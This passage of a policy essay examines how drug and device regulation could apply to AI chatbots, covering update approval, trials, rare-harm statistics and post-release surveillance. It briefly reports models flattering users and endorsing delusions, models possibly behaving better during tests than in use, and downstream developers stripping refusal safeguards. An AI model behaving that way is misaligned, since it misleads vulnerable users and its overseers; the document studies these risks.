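If OpenAI's update had counted as Type II, the company would have had to wait about two months. Five updates a year would have meant about 300 days of waiting, a serious drawback, although some of that time would have been spent looking for faults like the one in April. Drug law allows urgent safety changes to go faster. American drugmakers can strengthen a label warning immediately, while the FDA is still reviewing the change. An equivalent rule for AI would let companies tighten a safeguard or restore an approved version at once, and it would have covered both of OpenAI's repairs.

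Device law offers a way to avoid the wait, called a predetermined change control plan. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Summary minutes* (2026) describes this as a maker's plan that sets out certain modifications, the methods for making and controlling them, and an assessment of their impact. The regulator reviews the plan along with the device. For example, the maker of software that flags strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it every year on images from new scanners, test each version on a fixed set of scans, and release it only if it misses no more strokes than before. Each annual version could then go to hospitals without another review, but the maker would need a new review if it wanted the software to find tumours as well.

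The FDA issued final guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI devices in December 2024. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (González, Fuchs and colleagues, 2024) explains that a plan can cover new types of input, retraining, changes to the model's structure and a small extension of use to another group of patients. It cannot cover a change that alters the intended use or introduces new risks.

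A medical AI model can become less accurate without changing, because hospitals buy new scanners and their mix of patients shifts, much as an antibiotic stops working when bacteria evolve. Harvey (2026) warns in *Sharp focus* that this decline can go unnoticed for months. González and colleagues cite a finding that only 2% of FDA-approved AI devices reported an update with new data, which they blame on the cost and slowness of getting approved again. If a regulator treated every chatbot update as a new drug, companies might also leave known faults in place because fixing them would require another application.

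A change control plan might not have stopped the April update, though. OpenAI could have described regular retraining on users' ratings in advance and promised to release only versions that passed its tests, which this version did. González and colleagues note that neither the American nor the European rules define what counts as better or worse performance. They want makers to decide beforehand which measures matter and what happens when a new version is better for some patients and worse for others. The April update raised a similar problem, because users in the trial were pleased with it but the danger fell mainly on people who were unwell or in distress. A plan would have helped only if the regulator had required a measure of sycophancy and separate results for vulnerable users.

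### Companies that modify other companies' models

Companies that did not train a model can also change it. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) examines downstream developers, who adapt somebody else's model by training it further or building tools around it. They can give the model new abilities or weaken its safeguards, sometimes without meaning to. For example, a downstream developer might undo the original developer's training to refuse advice on obtaining chemical weapons.

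Regulators could grade changes to AI products as they grade variations to drugs. A company that adds a school's reading list to a homework model might simply notify the regulator, while one that retrains the model to play a devoted girlfriend would need approval. Williams and colleagues, who use generic and altered drugs as one of their comparisons, would also limit which companies face direct duties. They would begin with voluntary guidance and require the original developers to reduce the risks of later modification, for instance by restricting which changes customers can make. They would impose duties on modifiers, which might include testing for new dangerous abilities and reporting incidents, only where those companies could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

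One company normally holds the approval for a medicine and is responsible for every change to it. With an open-weight AI model, however, anyone can modify it, and its maker cannot recall the copies. Even when models stay on their maker's computers, many different people and organizations modify them, and Williams and colleagues doubt that one set of rules could suit them all.

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the AI Act, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on the legal duties of a model provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This threshold is easy to apply but a poor guide to danger, because removing a model's safeguards can take a tiny fraction of that power.

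### Intended use and actual effect

A regulator can review changes only to products it has authority over. In the United States, the intended-use rule keeps most chatbots out of the FDA's reach. The rule covers products meant to address disease or to affect the structure or function of the body. The FDA can infer a maker's intention from a product's label, advertising, design and circumstances of sale. In 2016 Congress excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has no connection with disease.

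*Chatbots Are Not Medical Devices*, an essay in the libertarian magazine Reason, defends regulating these products by their intended use. The makers of Rejoyn and DaylightRx market their apps as treatments for diagnosed conditions such as depression, and the FDA regulates them as devices. The makers of the chatbots Ash and Wysa offer emotional support and disclaim any diagnosis or treatment. According to the essay, device rules would make such help more expensive when therapists are scarce. But one of its main pieces of evidence that these bots work is Therabot, a research chatbot that reduced depressive symptoms by 51%. If a bot does that, its users have good reason to want proof of its safety, whatever its maker claims. The intended-use rule also gives companies a reason not to claim medical benefits. A company that tests its bot against depression and advertises the result needs the FDA's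 permission, while a rival that runs no trial and promises only "wellness" can usually start selling immediately.

Bernstein's alternative is to regulate companion bots by their effects on health. The obvious objection is that nearly every product affects health, including coffee, mattresses, video games and dating apps. A regulator with authority over anything that alters sleep or mood would have authority over most of the economy. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the FDA to use the word "device" only as the law defines it.

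The objection is strong against a general test of impact but weaker against Bernstein's plan, which names the products it covers. Congress did the same with tobacco in 2009, when it gave the FDA authority over it by name. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2000 that the agency could not regulate cigarettes under its powers over drugs and devices. Because the law named tobacco, nobody had to decide whether it also covered products such as coffee. Companion bots are harder to define than cigarettes, since any definition that covers the companion features of general chatbots will lead to disputes over customer-service bots with a friendly manner.

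Britain may try a middle course. Its Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) plans to consult by spring 2027 on judging a product's intended purpose partly by its functions, design and context of use, according to Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026). A bot with a therapist's name that runs daily mood checks could then count as a device even if it carried a disclaimer, while a word processor would not.

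### The FDA and mental health chatbots

In November 2025 an FDA advisory committee met to discuss mental health products that use generative AI, which composes its own replies. National Law Review's *Today's Goldilocks Problem* (2026) reports that the agency raised the risk that such products would miss suicidal thoughts, misread symptoms or draw users into unhealthy attachments. The committee discussed what clinical evidence makers should provide, which products need authorisation, and how makers should monitor software that adapts after release.

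The FDA has not authorised any generative AI product to treat a mental health condition. Moen (2026), in *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, checked the agency's list on 29 September and found none among its 1,614 authorisations of AI devices. Moen writes for a company with its own app, but the list is public, so readers can check it. In July 2026 the FDA cleared Motivista, a prescription app for certain symptoms of schizophrenia, but it does not hold conversations.

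Moen also says that nothing public followed the committee's meeting. The FDA has published nothing specific to mental health, but on 18 August 2026 it issued a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices of every kind. The paper suggests grading devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Some of its questions apply directly to therapy bots. The agency is considering whether ending advice to a patient with "talk to your doctor" makes it any less directive, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). It is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release if devices are monitored more closely afterwards.

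The paper is neither guidance nor a proposed rule. Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, after the October deadline, that patients, clinicians and companies had sent in hundreds of comments. Rick Abramson, who runs the FDA's digital health centre, has said the goal is formal guidance, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. But the paper concerns only products that already meet the legal definition of a device. Guidance based on it could settle how the FDA reviews a chatbot sold to treat depression without covering ChatGPT or Character.AI.

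### Britain's plan for AI that changes

The MHRA set up an independent National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025. A year later, the commission made 44 recommendations after hearing from more than 12,000 people. It concluded that existing rules suit products that change little and can be assessed at a single point in time. Lawrence Tallon, the MHRA's chief executive, told the BBC that AI products are different because "they learn, they adapt, they drift", as Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up* reported. His description combines two separate problems. Many AI devices learn nothing after release and change only when their makers update them, while drift can affect a model that nobody has changed. Change control plans deal with updates, but only monitoring will reveal drift.

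The commission recommends both. It also proposes staged authorisation, which it compares to a learner driver's L-plates. Under the plan described in the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), hospitals would first use a new model under close supervision and tight limits, and the maker would gain fuller authorisation once the model had performed well in practice. Monitoring would continue while the product was in use, and the public could search for safety information about it, including adverse incidents. Eastern Eye reports that the regulator could also remove approval from a product that stopped working effectively. Fines would help enforce the rules.

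Makers of many AI programs declare them to be in the lowest risk class, which lets the makers register them without outside review. The commission recommends further checks on some of these programs before use, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. AI scribes that only transcribe, summarise or draft letters are not devices under current British rules, but an update that suggested diagnoses could turn one into a device.

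The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026), but that did not change the law. Burges Salmon reports that the MHRA promised draft guidance on change control plans by December 2026 and a detailed timetable by spring 2027. When the MHRA agreed principles for such plans with its American and Canadian counterparts in 2023, it said its guidance would follow in 2024, so the guidance is late. A health bill now before Parliament would allow a future system in which the MHRA licenses devices itself instead of relying on outside approval bodies, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026).

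Supervised release would be hard to copy for companion bots because it relies on a clinician who can notice a wrong answer before it hurts a patient. A teenager talking to a bot at night has no one in that role. The closest equivalent might be a limited release to adult volunteers, with researchers tracking how they fare. Removing approval from a product that stops working also requires a standard for how well it should work. A stroke detector has one, but Bernstein's plan sets none for how much a companion bot should benefit its users.

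## Testing before release: what trials can and cannot show

A rule that companion bots must not make people lonelier would mean little unless makers could produce evidence of the bots' effect on loneliness. Drug makers get their best evidence from randomised controlled trials, which compare groups of people. AI companies mostly test what their models write, and only a few researchers have run trials to measure how it affects the people who read it.

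### How a randomised trial isolates an effect

If researchers compared people who already take the migraine pill with people who don't, the pill users would probably have more headaches, because people with bad migraines are the ones who ask for a pill. In a randomised trial, a computer randomly assigns people to the pill or the placebo. With enough people, the two groups will be similar in age, income, severity of illness and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. If the pill group then has clearly fewer headaches, the pill is the most likely explanation.

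Researchers usually take other precautions. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the staff who assess them know who got the pill, because people who expect to feel better tend to report that they do. Researchers also register their main question in advance, so that they can't pick out a flattering result afterwards. And they try to follow everyone they enrolled, since the people who drop out may be the ones the pill made ill.

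A randomized trial isolates the effects only of what researchers assign by chance. If patients who slept longer had fewer migraines, that would not show that sleep prevents migraines, since a migraine can keep someone awake. Chatbot trials often have this problem because researchers can assign people to different bots but can't easily control how long each person talks.

### How developers test models now

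The simplest test of a model is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) put 11,587 prompts to 11 leading models to measure how often they endorse what a user has done. Of these, 2,000 were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel, all by writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. Another 6,560 described harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed 47% of those.

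Question sets cost little to run, and a developer can rerun them after every update. But they usually test one answer at a time, and a model may have seen the questions during training. A model's results may also not apply to a product built on it. Business Standard describes a study published in *Nature* in April 2026, in which five models trained to sound warmer did worse on medical knowledge and endorsed more false beliefs. A company that makes a model act like a companion would therefore need to repeat the tests on the finished bot.

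Developers also ask experts to try to provoke harmful output, a practice called red-teaming. A tester might pose as a novelist who needs a realistic poison. Models can do this work too. Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, cites research in which an attacking model often got past another model's safeguards in fewer than twenty attempts.

Red-teaming can prove that a model is able to produce something dangerous. It gives little evidence of how often ordinary users will encounter it, and testers who find nothing may have looked in the wrong places. In *An FDA for AI? Pitfalls and Plausibility of Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) compare red-teaming with the stress tests that regulators run on financial firms. Regulators ran such tests before the 2008 crisis but did not imagine a severe enough fall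 in house prices. Advanced models, unlike drugs, might also learn in training to behave better during tests than in use.

Simulated conversations, in which a person or another model plays the user over many turns, can catch failures that single questions miss. In November 2025 the campaign group Common Sense Media and a Stanford laboratory tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI with invented teenagers in distress. According to Futurism's *Report Finds That Leading Chatbots Are a Disaster for Teens*, the bots did fairly well in brief exchanges that mentioned suicide openly, and much worse in long ones where the signs were indirect. When a girl with signs of psychosis, one of the invented users, said she had built a tool that predicted the future, Gemini called it "incredibly intriguing" and asked for details. OpenAI told Education Week (2025) that the assessment did not reflect its safeguards,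 which included crisis hotlines and alerts to parents.

Common Sense Media tested those alerts in 2026, after OpenAI introduced a default mode for under-18s called ChatGPT for Teens. The testers created more than a dozen teenage accounts and linked each to a parent's account. According to KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026), the bot refused sexual role-play and gave better answers in a crisis than before, but it still talked like a friend. Business Today's *ChatGPT for teens may not be as safe as parents think* reports that it failed to refer users to professional help in more than one in four cases where the testers thought it should. On new accounts, testers could discuss suicidal thoughts and self-harm for up to an hour without any alert reaching the parent. Alerts came only on much older accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations.

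OpenAI objected to the method, saying that the link between a teenager's account and a parent's takes several hours to activate. That could explain why new accounts triggered no alerts, although a delay of several hours is itself a weakness in a crisis alert. The FDA avoids some such disputes by reviewing trial plans before the trials start. Common Sense Media's institute also takes money from the OpenAI Foundation and from companies whose products it tests, so neither side is fully independent.

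Simulated conversations can also compare types of product. HealthDay's *Companion Chatbots Have Fewer Safeguards for Teens Than General-Assistant Chatbots* (2025) summarises a study of 75 conversations about teenage health crises with 25 chatbots. The researchers judged 83% of the general assistants' responses appropriate, against 22% of the companion bots'. General assistants referred the user to specific help in 73% of conversations and companion bots in 11%. The gap is large enough to take seriously, but the study averaged only three conversations per bot, and a bot that passed all three could still fail more than half the time.

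Researchers have recently tried to standardise the scoring. *Development, Validation and AI Chatbot Evaluation of the Adolescent Mental Health AI* (2026) presents a checklist, developed with clinicians, of what a good response to a distressed teenager should contain. Three models apply the checklist together, and the study measured how well they agreed with human scorers. The four chatbots tested covered more of the checklist when the invented teenager had moderate symptoms than when the symptoms were severe, the opposite of what safety requires. The four included Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5, whose makers had released newer models by the time the study came out in October 2026.

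The testing company Vals AI is building its own evaluations of how chatbots treat teenagers. Mock and Parham (2026) report in *Child AI Safety* that every model in one comparison recognised an explicit mention of suicide, but that some offered only a vague referral. Models often refused direct requests to act as a therapist or romantic partner, but refused less consistently when the same role developed from coaching, grief support or fiction. Vals has shared its detailed results with policymakers first, so outsiders cannot yet check them.

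All these methods measure a bot's behaviour, but not whether a real teenager is better or worse off after three months with it. They resemble the laboratory work done on a drug before it is first tested in people.

### Trials on people who use chatbots

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran one of the largest trials so far. They recruited 2,539 adults and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Participants were split into nine groups, which combined one of three formats (text only, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Only 981 people finished. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) and *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describe the results.

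By the end of the month, participants were on average slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less with other people. But the trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues accept that holidays or the season could explain both changes. The trial cannot show whether using ChatGPT makes people lonelier than not using it.

The result most relevant to regulation is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day finished the trial lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. But the researchers randomly assigned the voice and the topic, not the time spent, so the trial can't show whether heavy use made people lonelier or lonelier people used ChatGPT more.

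The researchers did randomise the voice. People given either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those using text, but these advantages faded with heavy use. People given a voice also talked for longer, and the researchers adjusted their figures for time spent. Since the voice itself probably lengthened the conversations, the adjustment may have removed some of its effect.

The average trial participant was 40 years old and used ChatGPT for just over five minutes a day. The heaviest user averaged 28 minutes. The trial did not test anything close to a 16-year-old confiding in a chatbot for months. OpenAI also analysed more than three million real conversations by computer, and Phang and colleagues found that a small number of people accounted for much of the emotional use, so an average over all users can hide what happens to this group.

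A smaller trial, described in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), did include people who did not use a chatbot. Researchers assigned 183 people to either chat daily with an AI companion or play word games for 21 days. They found no overall difference in loneliness or human relationships, and a month later the word games had proved more habit-forming. This counts against the idea that companion bots quickly isolate the average person. But if the groups were equal in size, a trial this small would usually miss any effect below about 0.3 standard deviations, and many useful or harmful effects in psychology are smaller than that.

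Therabot, the Dartmouth College research chatbot that the Reason essay cited, had a trial closer to those used for drugs. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that researchers gave 106 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders four weeks of unlimited use, while 104 others had no access. After eight weeks, users' depressive symptoms had fallen by 51% and their anxiety symptoms by 31% from their starting levels. People often volunteer when they feel especially bad and then improve anyway, so the bot's effect is the difference between the users' improvement and the control group's. That effect will be smaller than these figures if the control group also improved.

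The control group was on a waiting list, so everyone knew who had the bot, and the trial could not separate the effect of Therabot's methods from the effect of writing to something that responds. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care*, a review from October 2026, calls for larger trials that compare such bots with another treatment.

Some later trials compare one chatbot with another. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, divided 185 adults among a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT and questionnaires alone. This design can test whether the therapy adds anything to conversation with a general chatbot. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* describes a double-blind trial that the makers of Woebot, a self-help app, ran with 160 adults.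 Half used a version that composed its own replies, and half used a version that followed written rules. The trial lasted only two weeks, but it shows that blinding is possible when both groups use a chatbot.

That design could suit updates to companion bots. A company could randomly assign adult volunteers to the old or the new version, without telling them which, and compare their loneliness, sleep and hours of use. The trial would show whether the update made things worse for adults during the trial, but not whether either version is better than no bot at all.

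Cheng and colleagues applied a similar idea to a single feature, flattery. In three experiments with a total of 2,405 participants, they randomly assigned people to receive advice that either did or did not endorse their behaviour. In two, people imagined themselves in a quarrel and read one reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own in an eight-turn live chat.

Flattering replies made participants more convinced that they were right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined quarrels and 25% in the live chat. Their willingness to apologise or make amends fell by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. Neither a friendly tone nor telling people that the advice came from an AI significantly changed these effects. If that holds for other products, reminders that a bot is not human, which some laws require,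 will do little to reduce the effects of flattery.

These are good experiments, but they measured only ratings and intentions after one short exposure. Cheng and colleagues did not follow people to see who apologised. They made the live-chat model endorse users about as often as commercial models do, so its effect, the smallest of the three, is the most realistic.

### The arithmetic of rare harm

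Trials can measure changes in loneliness because every participant has a score, and a few hundred or a few thousand people are enough to detect a small average change. Suicides, psychotic episodes and other disasters are rare, so a trial may include no cases. If a harm affects a share p of users, the chance that none of n users experiences it is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so researchers need about 3/p users for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

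The table applies the rule and shows what each rate would mean for a product with 400 million weekly users, the figure Phang and colleagues gave for ChatGPT in early 2025.

| Share of users harmed | Users needed for a 95% chance of seeing one case | Cases among 400 million users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 4 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 400,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 4,000 |

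By the same rule, if 3,000 people use a bot and none comes to serious harm, researchers can rule out only rates above about 1 in 1,000. A harm slightly rarer than that could still affect hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT's users. Therabot's trial had 106 users, so it could at best have ruled out rates above about 1 in 35. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults*, a 2026 review, found eight randomised trials with 611 people in total. Even if all of them had used the AI without harm, researchers could rule out only rates above about 1 in 200.

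Seeing one case of self-harm is also much easier than showing that the bot caused it. Suppose 1 in 10,000 people would go to hospital after harming themselves during the trial without using the bot, and the bot doubles that rate. Researchers would need about 235,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. No maker is likely to run a trial that large for one version of a chatbot.

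Researchers can run smaller trials by enrolling the people most at risk. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's users are vulnerable, and it harms 1 in 1,000 of them and nobody else. The rate across all users is then 1 in 100,000, so a trial that enrolled users at random would need about 300,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. A trial of vulnerable users would need about 3,000.

No ethical trial can leave vulnerable people alone with a bot. Therabot's researchers watched the conversations, and CTBH's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* reports that staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. They were right to do so, but this means the trial tested Therabot under human supervision. Michael Heinz, the trial's lead author, warned that no generative AI agent was ready to work on its own in mental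 health.

Another option is to measure a warning sign instead of the serious harm itself. The FDA approves many drugs this way, accepting slower tumour growth, for example, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. A score for emotional dependence could serve the same purpose for chatbots if researchers first showed that it predicts serious harm. Researchers have not yet shown this. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review from July 2026, describes dependence on chatbots and the displacement of human contact as documented in some groups, but not yet measured as causal effects across the population.

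A developer can test far more conversations in simulation than in a trial with people, because even 300,000 simulated conversations put no one in danger. Simulations can uncover a reply that appears once in 100,000 conversations if the simulated users behave like real ones, but they can't show how a person would react to it.

Trials are also limited by their length. Those described here followed people for two months at most, while Adam Raine's relationship with ChatGPT developed over several months. Trials of companion bots before release could therefore reasonably test for common harms such as more loneliness, worse sleep or rising hours of use. Requiring trial evidence that a bot doesn't cause rare deaths would set a standard that drug makers don't meet either.

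### Carpenter and Ezell's case against approval for general-purpose models

This arithmetic works only if researchers know which harm to count. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone knows this for the most advanced general-purpose models. They think drug-style approval fits those models poorly for several reasons, including the difficulty of defining the product.

Their most important objection concerns unknown kinds of harm. Drug reviewers know that many medicines can damage the liver, and they know how to measure the damage and how often it leads to a transplant or death. That knowledge took a century or more to build. Nobody has comparable knowledge of the harms that could come from a model that can write software, give medical advice and act on its own.

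Carpenter describes total harm as insurers do, as the sum Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N, where N is the number of harmful events and each Y is the cost of one of them. To estimate it, a regulator needs a probability for N and a range for Y, and for some AI risks it has neither. The worst event so far is also a poor guide to the worst possible one, especially if models can cause damage in ways nobody has thought of.

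AI products can also harm people who don't use them, and trials among users would miss that harm, as they would have missed the danger from Mythos's hacking skills. Carpenter and Ezell add that companies could move to countries with weaker rules and still endanger people elsewhere, so agreement between countries would matter much more than it does for medicines.

An AI model can also do damage before release if someone steals its files or rebuilds something similar, whereas a drug that fails its trials is unlikely to hurt anyone afterwards. Approval at the point of sale would come too late to prevent such damage, so Carpenter and Ezell ask whether a regulator would have to approve large training runs, some later modifications or even the running of large data centres.

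They also question whether a regulator could see what AI developers were doing. The FDA knows which drugs are in human trials because makers must register them, while AI developers share little about their internal tests. Even drug makers are slow to finish follow-up studies after approval. For drugs approved in 2008, they had completed 26 of the 85 studies they owed the FDA five years later.

These objections to approval are strong for a general-purpose model as a whole but weaker for companion bots. Researchers can already name the main harms to a bot's users, such as encouragement of self-harm, dependence and reinforced delusions, and can measure at least some of them. The harm falls mainly on the user and begins when people start using the product. Uncertainty about which harms to test for is also a matter of degree. Drug regulators did not start with a complete list either, and they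 learned to look for damage to the fetus from thalidomide.

### The parts of approval that might work

Carpenter and Ezell, who do not rule out approval for AI, think the FDA's influence comes from combining required tests with the power to refuse. Companies that need permission run more tests than they otherwise would, and run them the way the regulator specifies. Drug makers also behave well because they will soon need approval for another product. This incentive could be even stronger for leading AI companies, which release new models several times a year, as long as the regulator might actually refuse.

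One proposal is to start with lighter rules and give regulators stronger powers later. Developers would register their models and report incidents, and regulators would learn from the reports which harms recur and how to define them. Researchers would turn today's scattered evaluations into standard tests whose results can be compared. Large training runs need so much computing power that the companies supplying it could help regulators find developers who fail to register.

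Under the 1906 Pure Food and Drugs Act, the federal government could inspect medicines and remove them only after they were on sale. Review before sale began in 1938. European countries long required less evidence than the United States did, but this did not lower American standards, and those countries later moved towards the American approach.

Carpenter proposes "speculative pathology" for harms that nobody has yet seen. Experts, and perhaps models, would write detailed accounts of what could go wrong, as armed forces do in war games, and estimate the harm each would cause. He warns regulators not to impose the strictest rule just because someone can imagine the end of the world. Stress tests based on these scenarios might partly replace large trials, but he knows of no financial regulator that requires a stress test before a product goes on sale, so someone would have to define what counts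 as a pass.

Carpenter and Ezell see a serious problem with relying on learning from harm, as their gradual approach does, because some catastrophes might be very hard to recover from. For those risks, they accept that stricter rules may have to come first.

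## Detecting harm after release and proving its cause

A harm too rare for any trial to find can show up once millions of people use a product, if someone collects the cases and knows how many would occur without it. Drug regulators call this work pharmacovigilance. Their methods are good at detecting unusual illnesses but poor at detecting a rise in common ones. This weakness matters for chatbots because suicide and mental breakdown are common enough that many users would suffer them even if the software had no effect.

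### How regulators find a signal

The FDA's database now holds tens of millions of reports of suspected drug reactions from patients, doctors and drug makers. Each report is weak evidence that a drug caused harm, because the patient may have been taking other drugs or the doctor may have guessed at the cause. Nobody can calculate a rate of harm from the database, because doctors never report most reactions and it doesn't count the people who took the drug and stayed well.

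Analysts get round the missing count by comparing reports with other reports. They check whether an illness makes up a larger share of the reports about one drug than of the reports about all other drugs. The simplest measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR):

PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)]

Here a is the number of reports that pair the drug with the illness, and b is the number that pair the drug with anything else. The letters c and d stand for the same two counts for all other drugs. The table gives invented figures for the migraine pill.

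| | Reports of liver failure | Reports of anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Migraine pill | a = 20 | b = 980 |
| All other drugs | c = 5,000 | d = 995,000 |

Liver failure makes up 2% of the pill's reports (20 of 1,000) and 0.5% of the reports about other drugs, a ratio of 4. By a common rule of thumb, a ratio of 2 or more is a signal if there are at least three cases and a statistical test indicates that chance is an unlikely explanation. A signal means that the possible link between the drug and the harm is worth investigating.

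A ratio of 4 doesn't mean that the pill quadruples the risk of liver failure, because the ratio also depends on how many other side effects are reported. If another 1,000 patients reported nausea, liver failure would make up 1% of the pill's reports and the ratio would fall to 2, even though the number of liver failures hadn't changed. Publicity can raise the ratio, because doctors who read about a suspected side effect start reporting it.

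Regulators therefore follow a signal with controlled studies. Researchers might search a health insurer's records for people who started the migraine pill and similar people who started a different one, then count the liver failures in each group. Or they might begin with patients who had liver failure and check whether they were more likely to have taken the pill than comparable people with healthy livers. Patients aren't randomly assigned the drug in either design, so researchers have to adjust for the differences they can see between the groups. If serious doubt remains, another randomised trial may be the only way to settle it.

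### What Vioxx showed

In 1999 the FDA approved Vioxx, a Merck painkiller widely used for arthritis. About 20 million Americans took it. It raised the risk of heart attack, but for five years reports of individual cases did little to reveal this. Many users were over 60, and when a 65-year-old has a heart attack, a doctor will think of age, smoking and cholesterol before a painkiller. Thalidomide's harm was easier to notice because the limb malformations it caused were so rare that a few cases in one clinic were enough to alarm a doctor.

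The first strong warning about Vioxx came from a trial of about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis, published in 2000. Heart attacks were several times as common among those who took Vioxx as among those who took naproxen, an older painkiller. But the trial had no placebo group, and Merck argued that naproxen had protected people's hearts, as aspirin does. An FDA-backed study of the records of 1.4 million members of a Californian health plan later suggested that Vioxx itself raised the risk, especially at high doses.

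A placebo-controlled trial settled whether Vioxx caused heart attacks and strokes. Merck was testing whether the drug prevented growths in the bowel, and had given about 2,600 people either Vioxx or a placebo for up to three years. Heart attacks, strokes and similar events occurred in only 46 people on Vioxx and 26 on placebo, but the yearly rates were 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patients, a ratio of about 1.9. The difference became clear only after about 18 months of treatment. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues later estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

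A trial of 2,600 people could detect the harm because it was common. If the drug had doubled a risk of 1 in 10,000, the trial would probably have missed it, and case reports might have too. Suicide among chatbot users poses the same problem, because it is too rare for a trial of ordinary size to detect an increase and too common for individual cases to stand out.

### Expected deaths among chatbot users

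Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, and people like them die by suicide at a rate of 10 per 100,000 a year. If the chatbot had no effect, about 10,000 users would still die by suicide each year, or about 190 a week. If everyone used the chatbot weekly, almost all of those who died would have talked to it in their last seven days, and some would have talked about suicide. Even a hundred lawsuits over these deaths can't show whether the chatbot raised the total.

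Now suppose that the chatbot raises the suicide rate by 5%, causing 500 extra deaths a year. That excess would stand out from chance variation, which is normally only about 100 deaths a year either way, but an error in the baseline could produce the same apparent excess. If the true rate for these users were 10.5 per 100,000 instead of 10, the same 10,500 deaths would occur with no effect from the chatbot. Real baselines are much less certain than that. The American rate is about 14 per 100,000, men die by suicide about four times as often as women, and nobody outside the company knows the ages, sexes and countries of a chatbot's users in enough detail to work out the expected figure within 5%.

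Benefits can go undetected for the same reason. If a chatbot prevented 500 suicides a year, lowering the total from 10,000 to 9,500, nobody would notice that either, and the people it helped would not appear in any lawsuit.

Researchers could use three kinds of data to find an excess of harm among users. The most basic links accounts to outcomes. A chatbot company can see that someone stopped writing, but usually not that the person died or went into hospital. A trusted body could match account details with hospital and death records without giving the company the medical records or the hospital the conversations.

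Researchers would also need records of use, which correspond to dose in drug studies. AI companies hold far better records than drug makers, who know how many pills they sold but not who took them. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that the Raine complaint alleges OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, rising from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. Conversation length matters too. *Parents of 16-year-old sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT advised on his suicide* (Duffy, 2025) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges. If long conversations are more dangerous, people who have many of them should do worse than similar people who spend the same time in short ones.

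A fair comparison group is the hardest thing to find. Heavy users of a chatbot may do worse because they were already miserable and used it more as a result. Researchers can partly address this by comparing people with themselves, checking whether each person's crises cluster in the weeks when they used the chatbot most. However, a person may also turn to the chatbot because a crisis has begun.

Software offers a better remedy, because companies often release an update to some users before others. If they chose the early group at random, each of these releases would be a randomised trial, though its statistical power would still be limited. If a company gave an update to a random half of 100 million users for a month, it would expect about 417 suicides in each half and could reliably detect only a rise of about 20% or more. Over a full year, it could detect a rise of about 6%. No company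 should keep a version in use for a year to find out whether it harms people if it already suspects that it does, but the comparison would have little downside for updates that nobody suspects.

Flagged messages and hospital visits for self-harm are far more common than deaths, so studies that counted them could detect smaller effects sooner. Outside researchers would need access to the data, under strict privacy rules, because the companies have a stake in the results.

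### OpenAI's figures on distress

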